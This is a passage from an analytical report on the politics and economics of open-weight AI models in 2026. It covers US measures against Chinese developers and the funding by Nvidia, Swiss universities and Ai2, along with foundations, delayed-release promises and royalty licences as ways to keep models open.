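K3 revived the debate in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* said the administration was certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. Instead, the White House backed off sanctions and trade bans for the time being after objections from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

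In August the administration finished a voluntary framework under which developers can submit closed models for government review before release. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The arrangement puts fewer checks on open models, which, unlike closed ones, a developer can't change or withdraw after release.

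In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu, of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation of American models, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). If the accusation is true, it matters to American companies, but a copied model isn't necessarily more dangerous than one trained without copying. Anthropic says its countermeasures have reduced the reasoning text others can extract from Claude by 90% to 99%.

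Congress has focused on what the government itself buys. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, or models "substantially derived" from them through fine-tuning, distillation or merging.

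That definition could cover some American models. Harvey's legal model is a fine-tuned version of Kimi K3, so it would probably count. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for Inkling, and the Defense Department would have to decide whether that made Inkling "substantially" derived from a Chinese model. The original developer's licence wouldn't matter, so an MIT-licensed model would be treated the same way as K3.

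On 20 November the House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. The committees compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace, and argued that cheap models create a dependence that Chinese developers are now starting to exploit. Their evidence for this "monetization phase" includes the new licence terms. But Meta's own licence has the same $20 million threshold, and a company that loses money on its models has an ordinary reason to charge for them. The committees' warning about the cost of switching is stronger, because companies often don't know which model is inside a product they buy, and replacing one can take months. Also on 20 November, two senior House Republicans urged Trump to support cheap American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US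 Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

Only one of these measures, a rule on chips, was in force by early December. Since 19 November, data centres that use advanced American chips to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed a licence, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule doesn't affect weights that are already public. It could slow the training of new Chinese models, but it could also give their developers another reason to publish them, since a company with too few chips needs other hosts to serve its customers. American companies could still download Chinese models and sell access to them, and Congress had not finished the defence bill.

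## What could keep models open for longer?

Once customers will pay for a developer's best model, giving the weights away costs the developer money. Sponsors, governments and charities have tried to replace that money. A developer can also promise future releases before it has a reason to stop, and a few companies have made such promises. Charging the companies that host the models is a compromise, and people disagree about whether it keeps models open or is a first step towards closing them.

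### Money from a chip maker

Nvidia is by far the largest sponsor of open models. It plans to spend $26 billion on them over five years, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*, which cites a filing with the American securities regulator and WIRED interviews with executives. Per year, that is a little over four times what Zhipu and MiniMax together spent on research, at their rate in the first half of 2026.

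The money pays for Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models. Nemotron 3 Super, released in March 2026, has 128 billion weights, less than a twentieth of Kimi K3's total, which lets many more organisations run it. According to Nvidia's *LLM Info*, the company also publishes training data, training recipes and the practice tasks it uses for reinforcement learning. Most open-weight developers keep these private. If Nvidia stopped developing Nemotron, outsiders would have a much better start on a successor than Llama's users had. On 1 December, Nvidia announced that Nemotron 4 Super would follow in early 2027, built partly with data and expertise from the Nemotron Coalition, a group of partner companies.

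Nvidia makes its money from chips, so it doesn't have to charge for Nemotron. But the $26 billion is a plan, and Nvidia's managers can change it. Tunguz thinks Nvidia is protecting itself against its own cloud customers by supporting open models, which keep a few closed laboratories from controlling access to AI. If so, Nvidia could have more reason to fund open models if those customers turned to their own chips, but it would also have less profit to fund them with.

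Nvidia could also keep its models open and design them to run best on its own hardware. The Decoder describes the plan as partly a way to keep developers tied to Nvidia's chips. Users would still have the weights but less choice about where to run them.

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 with more than 25 other companies, and Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* now lists more than 120 names. Members share tools for defending software and AI agents. Nvidia contributed a framework for testing and tracing what agents do, and Microsoft contributed a system that uses several AI agents to find software flaws.

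The alliance also asks governments to treat open models as useful for defence, so it could help prevent legal restrictions. It does little about the commercial pressure to close, because the announcement doesn't require members to publish any models. Mistral is the only member among the seven developers whose records appear earlier.

### Public money in Switzerland

Switzerland's Apertus is a language model from two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. They publish its weights, training data and code under Apache 2.0. Taxpayers cover the cost, so the team doesn't have to recover it from customers.

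The Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, has a small budget. It started with 10 million hours of GPU time, which would cost $30 million to rent at $3 an hour, and 20 million Swiss francs. The money has to last from 2025 to 2028, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*, and it also supports other projects.

| Funder | What it pays for | Commitment | Average per year |
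|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Its own open-weight models | $26 billion over five years | $5.2 billion |
| US National Science Foundation and Nvidia | The Allen Institute for AI's models for science | $152 million over five years | $30 million |
| ETH Board | The Swiss AI Initiative | 20 million francs over four years, in addition to GPU time | 5 million francs |

Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out in September 2025, according to an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products with Apertus and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind. Apertus' developers train it only on public data that they can lawfully use, which probably makes it somewhat worse.

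Some users don't mind if a model lags behind the frontier. Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus had four million downloads and at least 70 known deployments. The canton of Ticino is moving the automated translation of its administrative documents to Apertus, which helps its migration office keep personal files private. About 40% of the model's training data is in languages other than English. People also keep using older models for longer in translation than in most other work, so a public model can be useful there without keeping up with the frontier.

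Other users have been less satisfied. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus in a search tool that answers residents' questions, but has not used it for clients. Liip found that version 1.5, released in July 2026, gave more useful answers than the first version but still didn't stick to its sources as well as commercial models did.

Version 2.0 of Apertus is due in 2027, a year before the current funding ends. The team will then have to compete with other researchers for money and computing time, and Apertus already uses a large share of the public supply. Apertus also depends on American chips. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), says the model was trained on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, which Switzerland was lucky to have bought before the United States restricted their export.

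### A charity loses its model builders

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle with about 200 staff, publishes everything needed to rebuild its Olmo models. It has no shareholders who want it to close the models, but in 2026 it lost many of the people who made them.

Ali Farhadi, the chief executive of Ai2, left in March. He wanted to work at the largest scale, and the chair of Ai2's board, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary" for a non-profit. Farhadi then joined Microsoft, and by May at least ten former Ai2 people had done the same, including the core of the Olmo team.

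Ai2's funding was changing too. Its main backer, a $3.1 billion foundation that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen provided for before his death, was replacing Ai2's annual budget with project proposals, and people familiar with the change expected it to favour practical applications over building open models, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. A foundation spokesperson said that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same".

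Ai2 is still working on open models. In May its interim chief executive, Peter Clark, called them "fundamental to what we do" (Ai2, 2026), and a new computing cluster for the $152 million science project was running that month. In October Ai2 released software for training large mixture-of-experts models, the design Kimi K3 uses, and an 8-billion-weight model that writes scientific reports with citations. But it announced no new general-purpose Olmo model between September and November.

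Nathan Lambert, who also left in 2026, admits in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that Olmo was far from the frontier, even among models of its size. Lambert values it as research infrastructure because graduate students can study each step of its training. Lambert also thinks that openly published methods for the last stage of training are falling further behind those of the leading labs.

If Ai2 stopped releasing models, other researchers could continue from its data and code, an advantage over Llama, though they would still need money for training. But Nvidia supplies $77 million of the $152 million, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program*. Nvidia also funds Nemotron and is buying Hugging Face, so a change of plan at the company could hurt commercial, non-profit and community projects at once.

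### What a foundation can hold

A company that hands a software project to a neutral foundation usually gives up the project's name and control of its releases, though it can still sell a closed product based on the code. HashiCorp owned Terraform's name, so the people who objected to its new licence had to continue under a new name, OpenTofu. If the Linux Foundation had owned the name, HashiCorp would have had to leave the project and use a new name instead.

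This protection works much less well for models. If Alibaba gave the name Qwen and all its open weights to a foundation, the gift would add little, because anyone can already download those weights. Alibaba could train its next model privately under another name, and the foundation would have to raise tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to make a competitor, a cost software foundations rarely face.

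Foundations are more useful for the tools that all models share. The PyTorch Foundation already holds vLLM, and Hugging Face has offered it Safetensors, a file format that stores weights and can't carry hidden programs. If the foundation accepts, Nvidia will not control the format after buying Hugging Face.

Lambert has proposed a consortium whose members would pay for open models together. The Nemotron Coalition is similar in some ways, since its members contribute data and expertise. But Nvidia publishes the models under its own name, and the coalition would probably end if Nvidia lost interest in them.

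### Promises to open later

The Business Source License makes code open source after a fixed period, four years in HashiCorp's case. The company can't easily reverse this, because the code and the licence are already public when the period begins. An AI developer can more easily break a promise to publish a closed model later, because the model stays closed unless the developer uploads the weights.

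Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has made the best-known promises of this kind. Its practice was to release an older Grok model once a newer one was well established.

| Model | Launch | Weights public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | About 4 months |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | August 2025 | About 12 months |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Promised for about February 2026; not out by late July 2026 | At least 17 months |

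When xAI released Grok 2, Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. In February 2026, near the end of that period, he answered "Yes" when asked whether xAI would still release it, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). Late in July, Reddit users were complaining that it hadn't happened. When Nvidia announced the security alliance that month, it said only that SpaceXAI "plans to" publish Grok weights. The company had apparently still not released Grok 3 by early December, though it had launched the newer Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 over the summer.

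Even when xAI kept a promise to open a model, the release was limited. Musk called the 2025 release of Grok 2 open source, but the licence restricted commercial use and banned using the model to train other large models, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. xAI did not publish the training data or code.

Fear of losing sales is unlikely to explain the delay. Grok 3 was a year old by February 2026 and, judging by how quickly OpenRouter's customers switch models, was probably earning little. Preparing a release takes staff time, and the weights might reveal methods that the company still uses. It may also have had other priorities. In July it published the code of its programming tool, Grok Build, within days of a row over the tool uploading users' data. Willison presumed that it wanted to regain users' trust, and there was no similar urgency about releasing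 Grok 3.

Other developers have kept promises to release weights by a nearer date, as Moonshot did with K3 and Alibaba with Qwen3.8-Max. A promise to release weights within two weeks is much easier to keep than one for the following year, when the company may have a new strategy or new owners.

Releasing the weights of closed models a year late would do little for users at present, because the best open models are much less than a year behind the frontier. It would matter if everyone stopped releasing current models openly. Open models would then keep falling further behind, unless the leading closed developers each published their year-old flagships, which would hold the lag at about 12 months.

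A developer could bind itself to opening a model later by publishing the weights immediately under a restrictive licence that becomes permissive on a set date. Moonshot, for example, could let its condition for hosts expire a year after each release, when it would probably have lost most of its income from hosts anyway. AI developers don't seem to have tried this kind of licence, perhaps because few customers have asked for it. A closed developer could deposit its weights with a foundation and instruct it to release them, which would give foundations a more useful role in keeping models open.

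### Do royalties keep models open?

Supporters of royalties argue that they give a developer a reason to keep releasing open weights. A company that collects royalties from hosts would lose that income if it closed its next model, while a company that uses an MIT licence has no such income to lose. Moonshot's record fits this argument so far, since it published the weights of K3.1 Pro after it began requiring agreements from hosts.

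Royalties can pay for a new model only if people use the old one enough. Suppose hosts sell K3.1 Pro at Moonshot's prices, nine in ten tokens are input, and Moonshot receives 20% of sales. A million tokens would then cost customers $2.80, and Moonshot would get 56 cents. Hosts would have to sell about 360 trillion tokens for Moonshot to recover $200 million in training costs. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 33.6 trillion in one week in October, so a model that popular could earn back the $200 million in eleven weeks at these prices. But V4.1 Flash is probably popular partly because it is cheap, and few models are used nearly as much.

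Critics see royalties as a stage on the way to closing. Tunguz sums up the new licences as "open until you scale" and compares them to free products that start charging successful customers. The critics' best example is Alibaba, which kept its next flagship closed after introducing a paid licence. But Alibaba had also kept nearly all its earlier flagships closed, so the paid licence was more a brief departure from its usual practice than a step towards closing.

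MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis all kept publishing their source code after they tightened their licences, which also suggests that one restriction needn't lead to another. But an AI developer risks less than a software company by closing its next version, because its users can't easily fork the old one.

Subscriptions are another source of income that doesn't require a stricter licence. Lambert pointed out in Interconnects in March 2026 that demand for Moonshot's and Z.ai's coding subscriptions was very high even though anyone could download the models, because most people would rather pay for a cheap, convenient service than run a model themselves. Lambert still expected companies to become less open.

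In the invented example too, closing eventually beat royalties, but only at much higher sales than it needed to beat a permissive licence. Royalties can therefore keep a growing company open for longer, but they don't remove the reason to close if its model becomes popular enough.
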